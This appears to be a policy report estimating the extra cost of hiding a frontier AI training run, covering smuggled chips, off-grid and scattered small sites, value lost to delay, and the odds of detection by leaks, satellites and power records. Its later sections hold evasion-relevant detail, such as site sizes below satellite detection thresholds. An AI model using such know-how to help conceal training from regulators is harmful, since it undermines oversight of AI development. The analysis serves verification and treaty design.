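Old chips save buyers less than the difference in server prices, because they are slower. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, so a server with eight A100s is worth about 2.5. At June's price of 600,000 yuan, each H100-equivalent cost about $35,000. If a B300 counts about as much as a B200, a B300 server is worth roughly 20 H100-equivalents, which in June cost about $55,000 each in China and $27,500 in America. A100s were therefore cheaper in China for the same computing power, but they have less memory, use much more electricity for the same work, and are already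 five years old.

### Costs that the price leaves out

Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Independent shops in China do some repairs, and Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes shops that salvage parts from dead circuit boards. An owner without a warranty would still want more spares. Doubling the K2 project's 7 percent reserve would add about 5 percent to the total bill at American prices, and 9 percent at the Chinese price of April 2026.

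Buyers also lose money when sellers break their contracts. One supply contract from September, seen by Caijing, set a price of 10.3 million yuan including tax, with a penalty of 5 percent for late delivery and 30 percent if the seller passed the server to someone else. Those penalties are too small to stop sellers from breaking contracts when prices are rising. A broker gave the example of a server sold in advance for 7 million yuan that was worth 13 million when it arrived. The seller could pay the 30 percent penalty (2.1 million), sell to another buyer and still make 3.9 million more than by delivering. The broker said most of the servers available for immediate sale came from broken contracts like this. The price for future delivery is therefore low partly because the seller may not deliver.

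Some offers are fraudulent. Caijing describes a buyer who paid more than 8 million yuan for memory modules and lost it when the middleman emptied the account and left the country. In at least three or four deals known to Leiphone's source, the supposed seller had no servers and was collecting data on the buyer's finances and computing plans. Even honest sellers ask for a business license and proof of funds before they will talk. Sharing such information is a nuisance for a Chinese internet company, but the owner of a covert training run would be giving strangers information it needs to keep secret.

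Authorities may also seize a server in transit. None of these losses has a published average. A buyer who makes many small purchases could expect several of them.

### How many chips get through

Smugglers have moved enough chips to supply many large runs. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

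One of the two calculations behind the estimate starts where chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and then raised it for undiscovered cases. The result was about 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. It depends most on the assumed share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI sets anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

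The other calculation starts with the sellers in China. Reporters have counted dozens of them, and Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumed each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the busiest months of 2025. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting estimate was about 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

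Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer, so the two totals should be about equal, and they are close. This agreement is limited evidence that the totals are right, because both intervals span a factor of nine or ten and both estimates draw on some of the same press reports. Earlier estimates are of similar size. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

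Directly documented purchases are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in the procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI's list includes about 50,000 chips that Megaspeed imported but Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites, though nobody has proved that they went to China.

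Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That roughly fits Epoch AI's figure of 3 percent of the world's chips. But even the low estimate of 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be enough for 36 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, since each would take a year on about 8,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization. No single buyer is known to hold close to 290,000.

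### How well the comparison fits a covert run

The Chinese buyers had a much easier task than the owner of a covert training run. The exports broke American law, but Epoch AI notes that selling the chips inside China is legal. Sellers advertised on Douyin and Xiaohongshu, two of the country's largest social media platforms. Buyers also hid little, and Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* found the restricted chips in more than 100 public tenders and academic papers. Buyers didn't have to conceal the data center or the training, and they could take a broken server to a repair shop.

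Someone hiding a training run from their own government could not safely do any of this. Fewer people would sell to them, and those who did would charge more because they would risk arrest at home. The 2025 markups are therefore too low an estimate of what such a buyer would pay.

The markups of late 2026 are probably higher than they would be under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because fewer buyers would compete for illegal chips. In China, a whole industry competes for smuggled chips because it has no adequate legal supply. Under the treaty, companies could still own large numbers of chips as long as they kept them in monitored facilities. Most would do that, and only the few that wanted to hide their work would bid for unmonitored chips.

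Today's rules create no black market, because neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 restricts who may buy chips. A developer can buy them at the normal price and not declare the run. Even the draft treaty leaves small groups of chips unmonitored, so Rahman's estimates for scattered sites use ordinary hardware prices. Buyers would pay a markup under such a treaty if authorities also tracked sales closely enough to notice one buyer behind hundreds of small orders. In that case, the 2025 markup of 14 to 50 percent, which adds 10 to 37 percent to the total cost, is a reasonable starting point. The 82 percent markup in April 2026 is an example of how much one successful prosecution can raise the markup.

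An owner who bought chips before the rules tightened avoids the markup, but by using them for a secret run, the owner gives up the chance to sell or rent them out at the higher price.

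## What secrecy costs in time and lost revenue

Hiding a training run usually makes it slower, and the developer's bills don't include the revenue lost to the delay. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes almost ten months on 10,000 H100s but under a month on a tenth of a 1 GW data center. Even if secrecy wasted no computation, the model trained on 10,000 H100s would arrive about nine months later.

The cost premium leaves out this delay, which makes the model worth less. How much less depends mostly on how fast everyone else is improving. A company also gives up revenue if it can't openly sell a model it isn't supposed to have.

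### What a year's delay costs a data center

*The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), models the finances of a hypothetical 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. Each site's value combines its income and costs over 12 years with an estimate of what the business would be worth afterward. In the model, an American site is worth about $10 billion. Opening it a year late reduces that value by $543 million, or about 5.5 percent, more than any other setback in the report's table.

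| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |

In the model, a one-year delay costs much less than a year's income, which would be over $2 billion at the nearly $200 million a month the site earns when it first reaches full capacity. This is because the delay moves all the income, and most of the spending, a year into the future instead of cancelling a year of income. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discount future money by 6 percent a year after inflation, so money that arrives a year late is worth 5.7 percent less. On $10 billion that is $570 million, which is close to the model's result, so the discount rate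 explains nearly all of the cost of delay.

The figure is probably too low for a covert owner who already has the chips. The model assumes that the owner of a delayed site also buys its chips later, and that later generations of chips will be about as profitable as the current one. But chips that have already been bought lose value in storage. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, chips equivalent to $1 million worth today will cost about $670,000 in a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that their site's monthly revenue could fall from nearly $200 million to tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips, so an owner who leaves new chips idle loses the months when they would earn the most.

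Idle chips also raise the cost premium. If an owner collects hardware in many small purchases, and the average chip waits three months before a ten-month run begins, the owner pays for 13 months of hardware to get ten months of work. This raises the hardware cost by 30 percent and the total bill by about 22 percent.

But leaving the grid can save time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site with its own generators takes about 18 months to start operating, compared with 30 months for one that waits for a grid connection. In their model, starting a year earlier is worth more than the cost of doubling the electricity price. A covert off-grid site may therefore recover the extra cost of its power if its owner can get equipment and permits as quickly as other developers.

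### How quickly a model loses value

AI models lose value quickly because competitors keep releasing better and cheaper ones, so a discount rate of 6 percent greatly understates the loss from a delay. At that rate, a model that arrives nine months late would be worth only about 4 percent less. That might be right for a toll road, which earns much the same whenever it opens.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated the finances of GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model for four months in late 2025. During those months OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products and spent about $4 billion on the computation to run them, for a gross profit of $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, so if GPT-5 had come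 out nine months late, it would never have been a leading model.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling about 13-fold each year, or almost sevenfold over a nine-month delay. Customers buy more as prices fall, so the owner's revenue would drop by less. But the late model would also face free competitors. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models running on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier.

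OpenAI's recent results give some idea of what an uncompetitive model costs. The company released GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026 to a cool reception. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than the company had hoped, a shortfall of about $1 billion a month. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 had a 5.9 percent share of spending by software developers, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. The new model can't explain the whole shortfall, because revenue had already been flat for more than six weeks before its release.

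### The longest run worth starting

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long a run can last before a later and shorter one overtakes it. They imagined a developer who wants to do as much useful computation as possible by a fixed date, D, and has to choose when to start. An early start gives more training time. A late start gives better chips, better algorithms and usually a larger budget. If these improve together at a rate of g per year, a run that starts at time s does useful computation in proportion to

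**e^(gs) × (D − s)**

The first part is how fast the run can go with what is available at the start, and the second is how long it lasts. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives D − s = 1/g. Waiting one more month makes the run faster by g/12 but a month shorter, and the gain and loss balance when the run lasts 1/g years. Splitting g into hardware, software and investment gives the longest worthwhile run:

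**T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)**

Each g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth multiple. Rahman uses growth of 1.37 times a year for chip performance per dollar, 3 times for algorithms and 3.5 times for spending on frontier training. Their logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to about 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or 4.5 months.

Newer figures change the limit only a little. Epoch AI's latest estimate of 1.49 for chips shortens it by a few days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in computing expenditure at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI, and using either figure for investment moves the limit by about a week. The software rate is the most uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.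 With sixfold progress and the newer chip figure, the limit is about three and a half months.

Epoch AI leaves investment out of its calculation because a developer whose budget grows can add new chips during a run instead of waiting to start. This gives a limit of about nine months. That figure is better for a covert owner who wants the most from a fixed budget, while the shorter limit is better for judging whether the owner can keep up with rivals whose budgets are growing. Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027.

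A developer who rents chips can finish even faster by waiting until shortly before the deadline, then using a very large number at once. A covert owner can hardly rent that many without attracting the provider's attention.

The same expression shows how much an owner loses by training for longer or shorter than the ideal time. The table compares runs that end on the same day, using Rahman's growth rates for today and under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

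| Length of run | Share of the best possible result, today | Share of the best possible result, strict treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 100% | 42% |
| 10 months | 65% | 74% |
| 1 year | 50% | 82% |
| 2 years | 7% | 100% |

At today's growth rates, a covert run loses about a third of the useful computation if it lasts ten months and nearly all of it if it lasts two years. A determined owner might accept the ten-month loss.

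### Why a treaty that slows everyone makes slow runs cheaper

For the treaty scenario, Rahman assumes that hardware improves by 6 percent a year, software by 50 percent and investment by 3 percent, based on correspondence with Scher and colleagues. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030, which add up to 0.493, so the longest worthwhile run is 740 days, or about two years. Existing chips, algorithms and budgets stay competitive for longer, so a developer who starts later has less of an advantage.

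A run that lasts 740 days needs less than a fifth as many chips as one that finishes in 4.5 months, so the owner has fewer chips to buy and house, though the cost per chip-year is the same. The finished model would also keep its value for longer, because lawful competitors couldn't train above 10^24 FLOP.

Software accounts for more than four-fifths of the remaining time pressure. The treaty is meant to stop progress in algorithms altogether, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. If the treaty did stop software progress, and hardware and investment still grew at 6 and 3 percent, the limit would rise to over 11 years. The owner's main reason to hurry would then be the risk of discovery.

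Slower progress also makes waiting less attractive. Today, an owner who faces a 100 percent cost premium could offset it by postponing the run for about six months, while better chips and algorithms halve the cost. At the treaty's growth rates, the same saving would take about a year and a half.

### The revenue that a hidden model can't earn

Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes an example by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the following year. If secrecy raised the cost of training by 50 percent, the owner would spend an extra $50 million. Keeping the model off the market would also lose the $200 million in revenue, but it would save the cost of serving customers. At the gross margin of about 30 percent that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI in the GPT-5 period, the lost profit would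 be about $60 million, close to the extra cost of hiding the training run.

The lost revenue depends on what the law forbids. Neither the EU nor California bans large models, so a company that concealed the size of a training run could still sell the model, and would lose little revenue unless someone questioned its origin. Under the draft treaty, the model itself would be illegal, so to sell it the company would have to give customers, investors and regulators a false account of how it was made.

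A model that performs much better than its declared training would suggest could raise suspicion, but it wouldn't prove secret training, because a developer with unusually good methods could honestly produce such a model. The wide range in Ho and colleagues' estimates of algorithmic progress shows how hard it is to say how much computation a given level of performance requires.

A company that keeps its model entirely secret can't take credit for it either. Sevilla and colleagues point out that even an unprofitable model demonstrates progress, which attracts customers and helps the company raise money for the next one. This matters a great deal to a company that depends on outside funding. OpenAI, for example, expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and is trying to raise $20 billion, down from a target of $30 billion, Huxiu reports.

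### Which uses survive secrecy

Secrecy interferes least with using a model for research inside the company. A strong model can help write code and run experiments for the next one, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues list such compounding gains among the reasons developers value speed. The lessons staff learn from training it also carry over to later models.

Internal use still needs chips. Rahman notes that the computation used to run a model over its lifetime is usually within a factor of ten of the computation used to train it. Heavy use could therefore require as much hidden hardware as the training run did, or more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value internal use at the rent the chips could have earned, which is about $10 an hour per chip when the site's chips are new. At that rate, a research team that uses 1,000 of them around the clock gives up about $88 million a year.

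Quietly improving a product the company already sells could be worth more. One percent of OpenAI's revenue is $500 million a year, or $150 million in gross profit at a 30 percent margin. That is two and a half times the $60 million cost of a declared run of 10^26 FLOP, so even a small improvement could pay for a substantial premium for secrecy. But no one has measured how much a hidden model would add, and a large improvement would be harder to explain than a small one. This use also doesn't necessarily avoid the duty to declare, since the EU's rules can cover internal use.

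A military program has no customers or investors to lose, so the harm from delay depends on how quickly rival states progress. A two-year secret program would probably produce an outdated model at today's pace, but it could still produce one of the best models in the world if most countries obeyed a treaty that slowed AI development.

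## Adding the parts into a total premium

Hiding a training run at one site or a few large ones would add roughly 10 percent to its cost if the owner can buy chips lawfully. Spreading the run over dozens of tiny sites and buying the chips on a black market would make it about seven times as expensive. No published source gives these totals, which were calculated for this report by putting the estimates from earlier sections into the cost formula.

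Each calculation starts from a declared bill of 100, with 73 for chips, 19 for the facility, 7 for electricity and 1 for staff. It adjusts each part, adds them up and divides the total by the share of the work that still counts. The low column uses favorable values for every input, and the high column uses unfavorable ones. Both extremes are unlikely because few owners would face all favorable or all unfavorable values at once.

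### One hidden site with its own power

The first case is a ten-month run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s at a 13 MW off-grid site. The owner buys the chips legally at the normal price.

Power costs $101 per MWh in the low column, the price at a large gas plant, and $125 in the middle column, the price with gas engines. The high column uses $275, the midpoint of the range Newkirk and colleagues give for small isolated gas plants. Every $10 above the grid price of $92 adds between 0.8 and 1 to the bill, depending on how much power the equipment draws, and the tables round this up to 1. In the middle column, the facility costs 14 percent more than a large one and staff costs double. In the high column, the facility costs 26 percent more, staff costs triple, and inefficient cooling raises electricity use by 32 percent.

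| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Facility | 19 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| Electricity | 7.9 | 10.3 | 33.4 |
| Staff | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Bill** | 100.9 | 106.9 | 133.3 |
| Share of work that still counts | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Cost of the same useful work | 101 | 108 | 136 |
| **Premium** | 1% | 8% | 36% |

This site loses only 1 or 2 percent of its running time to power failures, because power at these prices should include backup. A plant without backup might lose 9 percent, but adding that loss here would count both the cost of spare engines and the cost of the outages they prevent.

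If the declared run would also use on-site gas at $125, the middle premium falls to about 3 percent.

### A few large sites joined by fiber

The second case has four sites of 25 MW each, with their own gas power and 500 kilometers of private fiber between them. The fiber costs about $27 million to lay, or $3.5 million a year if it stays in use for decades. The sites cost about $850 million a year, so the fiber adds about 0.4 percent. The low column uses 0.2 percent, from Epoch AI's plan for 23 much larger sites.

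In the middle column, exchanging data makes the run 5 percent longer, so the useful share of the work is 0.99 / 1.05 = 0.94. In the high column, the owner has no private fiber and relies on low-communication training. Its efficiency factor of 0.8 matches the loss in published tests with eight copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. An owner either pays for fast links or loses computation without them, so no column includes both in full. The high column also assumes a power price of $165 and slightly smaller sites.

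| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Facility | 19 | 19 | 21.6 |
| Electricity | 7.9 | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| Staff | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fiber | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Bill** | 101.1 | 103.7 | 110.9 |
| Share of work that still counts | 1 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Cost of the same useful work | 101 | 110 | 141 |
| **Premium** | 1% | 10% | 41% |

### Many small sites with black-market chips

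The third case is a run of 10^25 FLOP at sites that are each below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. It uses 10^25 rather than 10^26 FLOP because estimates for larger runs at such small sites are much less certain.

The middle column follows Rahman's run at 34 sites with 100 Mbps connections. The run's training efficiency factor is 0.37, and the factor for training a model of the wrong size is 0.63. Multiplying them shows that only 0.23 of the work is useful. The chips have extra memory and cost 12 percent more than H100s. Dividing 1.12 by 0.23 gives 4.9, close to the multiple of 4.8 calculated directly from the hardware costs.

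The low value assumes 1,000 Mbps connections, at which 0.44 of the work counts. The high value assumes that the treaty also limits memory at each site. Rahman estimates that this limit would raise the hardware cost by about 50 percent, which lowers the share of work that counts to about 0.14. The hardware cost could rise by more, because Rahman also estimates that the owner would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

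The low column uses a chip markup of 14 percent and the middle column uses 50 percent, as in China in 2025. The high column uses 100 percent because Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that cooling adds about 60 percent to the power a small site's computers use, with a range of 30 to 110 percent. At a large site, all overhead combined adds 14 percent. Parshall also expects each site to need a technician about once a year, so one person could look after all 34. The staff figures below range from one part-time technician to two full-time ones. The high column also assumes that 40 percent of the facility's capacity goes unused.

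| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 83.2 | 122.6 | 146 |
| Facility | 19 | 23.9 | 39.9 |
| Electricity | 8.0 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| Staff | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **Bill** | 112.2 | 159.3 | 204.8 |
| Share left after training losses | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Share of time not lost to repairs | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cost of the same useful work | 260 | 721 | 1,590 |
| **Premium** | 160% | 620% | 1,490% |

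The facility costs are rough estimates, since the published prices stop at sites of 1 MW and a room in an existing building might be cheaper. But even a free facility would lower the middle premium only to about 510 percent.

The middle run passes the EU's threshold, but its model is only as good as one from a declared run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That declared run would cost about $4 million, and the covert run would cost nearly $30 million. At December 2026 black-market prices, the covert run would cost more than $80 million, almost 22 times as much as the declared one.

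### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time. The first column of results shows the effect of each change on a declared run, and the second shows how much the same change contributes to the middle version of the small-site run. One point is 1 percent of the declared run's cost.

| Change | Points added to a declared run | Points added to the small-site run |
|---|---|---|
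| Facility costs 26 percent more | 5 | 22 |
| Power costs twice the grid price | 9 | 58 |
| Chips cost 50 percent more | 37 | 185 |
| Owner abandons the chips after two years | 73 | 555 |
| Chips cost 445 percent more (December 2026) | 325 | 1,650 |
| Only 0.23 of the work counts | 335 | 556 |

Power adds about a tenth to the cost of a declared run, a moderate chip markup adds tens of percent, and training losses multiply the cost. But late-2026 chip prices add nearly as much as training losses do.

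The three cases above assume that the owner can sell the chips or use them for other work afterward. If the owner has to abandon them after a ten-month run, the cost of that run includes their full purchase price instead of a fifth of it, and the total rises from 100 to 392. Even after two years of use, the owner would lose about half of the purchase price by abandoning them, based on the recovery factor of 0.24 that Epoch AI uses for servers.

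Other breakdowns of the bill put the inputs in the same order as Epoch AI's. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the capital cost of a data center at $4.5 million per server rack, including $3 million for the rack itself, and running costs at $190,000 a year, including $105,000 for electricity. With the same recovery factors, chips make up 65 percent of the annual bill and electricity 10 percent, so a 50 percent chip markup would add 33 percentage points instead of 37. The investment firm New Street Research, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, estimates that depreciation of computing equipment costs about seven times as much as electricity.

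The chips' age could matter more than the exact shares. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that this data center will hold 2.02 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. That is about $18,800 per H100-equivalent, including the building. At Rahman's prices, an H100 costs about $50,000, including its share of servers and networking but not the building. An owner who could get only older chips at those prices would pay at least 2.7 times as much for the same computing power.

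### How the costs multiply

In the middle small-site run, only 23% of the work counts, so the owner needs more than four times as many chips, and pays the black-market markup, space, power and repairs for each one. The changes in the small-site case total about 400 points when each is added separately to a declared run, but about 620 when they are combined. More than a third of the premium therefore exists only because the problems occur together.

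The formula also leaves out the fact that adding sites makes the existing ones less efficient. In Rahman's model, going from 34 sites to 101 triples the hardware cost but yields only about 20 percent more useful computation after adjusting for model quality. A declared run of 10^25 FLOP needs about $10 million of hardware. Matching it with Rahman's designs, which are not optimized for model quality, would cost between $91 million and $441 million at normal chip prices.

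These interactions make it easy to count a loss twice. Rahman's hardware costs already include the extra chips that make up for efficiency lost in training, so dividing those costs by η would overstate the premium. For the largest runs, they also include chips that sit idle waiting for data, so lowering utilization to account for that idle time would count it twice. A rental price usually covers the building and electricity as well as the chips, so adding those separately would usually count them twice too.

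Time can also be counted twice. Newkirk and colleagues calculate a "speed-adjusted" cost of energy that gives credit for computing done sooner. By that measure, direct-current solar microgrids are the cheapest option in 85 percent of the American locations they modeled, though they are rarely the cheapest on energy cost alone. The speed-adjusted figure is useful for deciding where to build, but it already includes the value of time. An owner who used it in the total premium would have to leave out any separate gain or loss from the construction schedule.

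### How other published totals compare

The closest published figures count hardware or sites rather than the total cost. Rahman estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much at scattered sites, but that estimate covers only buying hardware at normal prices. The small-site total above is higher because it also includes the black-market markup, the other running costs and the adjustment for model quality.

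ChinaTalk provides a partial total for a country that obeys limits on chips instead of evading them. It compares 400 MW data centers in China and the United States over three years. Its figures for construction, hardware, electricity and staff add up to about $10.4 billion for the American site and $6.9 billion for a Chinese site with Huawei chips. The Chinese site has only about half the usable computing power, so each unit of computing power costs about 30 percent more than at the American site. With Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese site costs $16.6 billion and each unit costs about 75 percent more, although ChinaTalk describes the two countries' computing power per dollar as similar in that case.

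A buyer who could get enough Huawei systems would have little reason to pay a black-market markup of hundreds of percent. Late-2026 prices therefore suggest that Huawei systems are scarce or poor substitutes for Nvidia's. ChinaTalk reports that a shortage of advanced memory limits Huawei's production.

Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to an estimate from the policy scenario Plan A, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The estimate doesn't include a monetary cost, but it suggests that specialized chips are the only practical choice, even at a large markup.

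Parshall's results differ most from Rahman's, despite using the same simulator. Parshall corrected how the simulator searches for the best design and reduced the penalty for disagreement between copies of the model. For a two-year run of 10^26 FLOP, Parshall finds that 298 sites with 16 chips each would be enough, compared with Rahman's 4,706. Part of the difference comes from Parshall assuming connections of 1,000 Mbps instead of Rahman's 100 Mbps. At 10^25 FLOP, the faster connections alone cut Rahman's own count from 34 sites to 16.

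If training at separate sites wasted no computation, Parshall's 10^26 FLOP run would need only 124 sites, so the waste multiplies the hardware needed by 2.4. That multiple probably doesn't account for model quality, because Parshall's 15 sites at 10^25 FLOP nearly match Rahman's 16, which don't account for it either. If the models were as undersized as in Rahman's largest run, an equally good model would take about 11 times the hardware of a declared run. Rahman's figures instead give a multiple of 180, so any estimate for a run this large at tiny sites could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

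Larger sites remove most of the loss. With 128 chips at each site, Parshall's run of 10^26 FLOP needs 19 sites and about 23 percent more chips than a run without losses. Even at 10^27 FLOP, it needs only 25 percent more chips, while 16-chip sites would need 27 times as many. With eight times the memory, each site could hold a model of about 730 billion parameters, close to the best size for 10^26 FLOP, so the adjustment for model quality would be small.

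Such a site would draw about 200 kilowatts. With normal chip prices, 25 percent more hardware, and the small-site case's middle values for buildings, cooling, staff and repairs, the bill is 109.7 × 1.25 / 0.96 = 143, a premium of about 40 percent. A 50 percent chip markup would raise the premium to about 90 percent. An owner hiding only from the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 could use sites this size or larger.

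## The chance of being caught and how monitoring rules change it

The owner of a covert run must weigh its extra cost against the chance of detection, which means someone discovering the run and tracing it to them before it has served its purpose. Nobody has measured this chance for AI training. The closest figure is Epoch AI's assumption that about 25 percent of chip smuggling is discovered. New monitoring rules could raise the chance of detection, and some would also make the covert run more expensive.

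### A simple model of detection

Suppose that every person who knows about a run, and every site it uses, adds a small and independent risk of discovery each month. The chance that at least one of them gives the run away is

**detection probability = 1 − exp(−risk × exposure)**

Exposure is the number of people or sites multiplied by how long they are involved. Fifty people who keep a secret for two years make 100 person-years. If the risk of detection is 1 in 1,000 per person-year, risk × exposure is 0.1 and the detection probability is 9.5 percent. Ten times the exposure raises that probability to only 63 percent, because it grows more slowly as it approaches certainty.

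Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used nearly the same formula to work out how long large conspiracies could stay secret. Grimes estimated the risk per person from three that came to light:

- the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program (30,000 people, 6 years)
- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis (6,700 people, 25 years)
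- faulty forensic work at the FBI (500 people, 6 years)

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out within that time, and estimated about 4 leaks per million person-years for each of the first two cases and 245 for the FBI.

The next table applies these rates to two of Rahman's designs, which spread a training run over tiny sites for about two years. The numbers of people and the risk per site are assumptions.

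| | Small operation (10^25 FLOP) | Large operation (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| People who know | 50 | 1,000 |
| Sites | 34 | 4,706 |
| Detection at 4 leaks per million person-years | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Detection at 245 leaks per million person-years | 2.4% | 39% |
| The same, plus 1 discovery per 1,000 site-years | 9% | over 99.9% |

The results for people are probably too low, because Grimes deliberately counted everyone who might have known, including the whole staff of the National Security Agency. If only the 28 FBI agents who did the disputed hair analysis had known, the rate would be about 4,400 per million, and the small operation would have a 36 percent chance of detection. But Grimes could study only secrets that came out, and including those that never did would lower the average. The risk per person is therefore uncertain by a factor of about a thousand.

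Fifty people would also be a small team. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who would notice a secret project, such as the people who build and maintain the data centers.

### Why the risks are not independent

The formula assumes that one person's decision to talk doesn't affect anyone else's. But people on the same project share an employer, so they may all be loyal or all resentful. Suppose that risk × exposure is equally likely to be 0.1, for a loyal team, or 1.9, for an unhappy one. The average is 1, which would give a detection probability of 63 percent if the risks were independent. The true probability is 47 percent, because an unhappy team's extra leaks add little once the first one has exposed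 the run. The model therefore tends to overstate the chance of catching large operations.

Rahman points out that a single inspected site can yield evidence of all the others. But inspectors might find a few chips and be unable to prove that they belong to a larger run. If only one discovered site in ten led back to the owner, the chance of detecting the large operation would fall from over 99.9 percent to 76 percent.

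The risk also changes over time because investigators build on earlier tips, so a project that has already aroused suspicion faces a higher risk each month than a new one. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) limited the original formula to a constant number of people, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) gave a version in which the number can change. That version still keeps each person's weekly risk the same however long the secret has lasted.

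### Small sites are harder to see but leave more traces

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 MW, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. In one test it cites, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Sites above 10 MW stand out because few buildings with the same floor area have similar cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's, and at 100 it looks like any commercial building's.

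Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, few enough to check individually. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

These limits apply to owners who aren't trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined owner could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. As chips improve, a site will also be able to do more computing with the same power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year, so a site just under 10 MW could do about four times as much computing after three years.

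The cheapest ways to hide a run are the easiest to see, because the designs with premiums of around 10 percent all use sites large enough for satellites to find. Nineteen sites of 200 kilowatts each would be far less visible, but the premium would be about 40 percent.

Spreading out creates other risks, because more sites mean more purchases, leases and repair visits. Baker and colleagues list the people who might know about hidden computing, including construction workers, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and legal staff. Rahman argues that authorities in a market economy could easily detect a private company's purchases on the scale of these runs. That is plausible for the $3.8 billion of hardware in the 10^26 run, but less so for the $31 million in the 10^25 run, which would buy fewer than 60 B300 servers at American prices.

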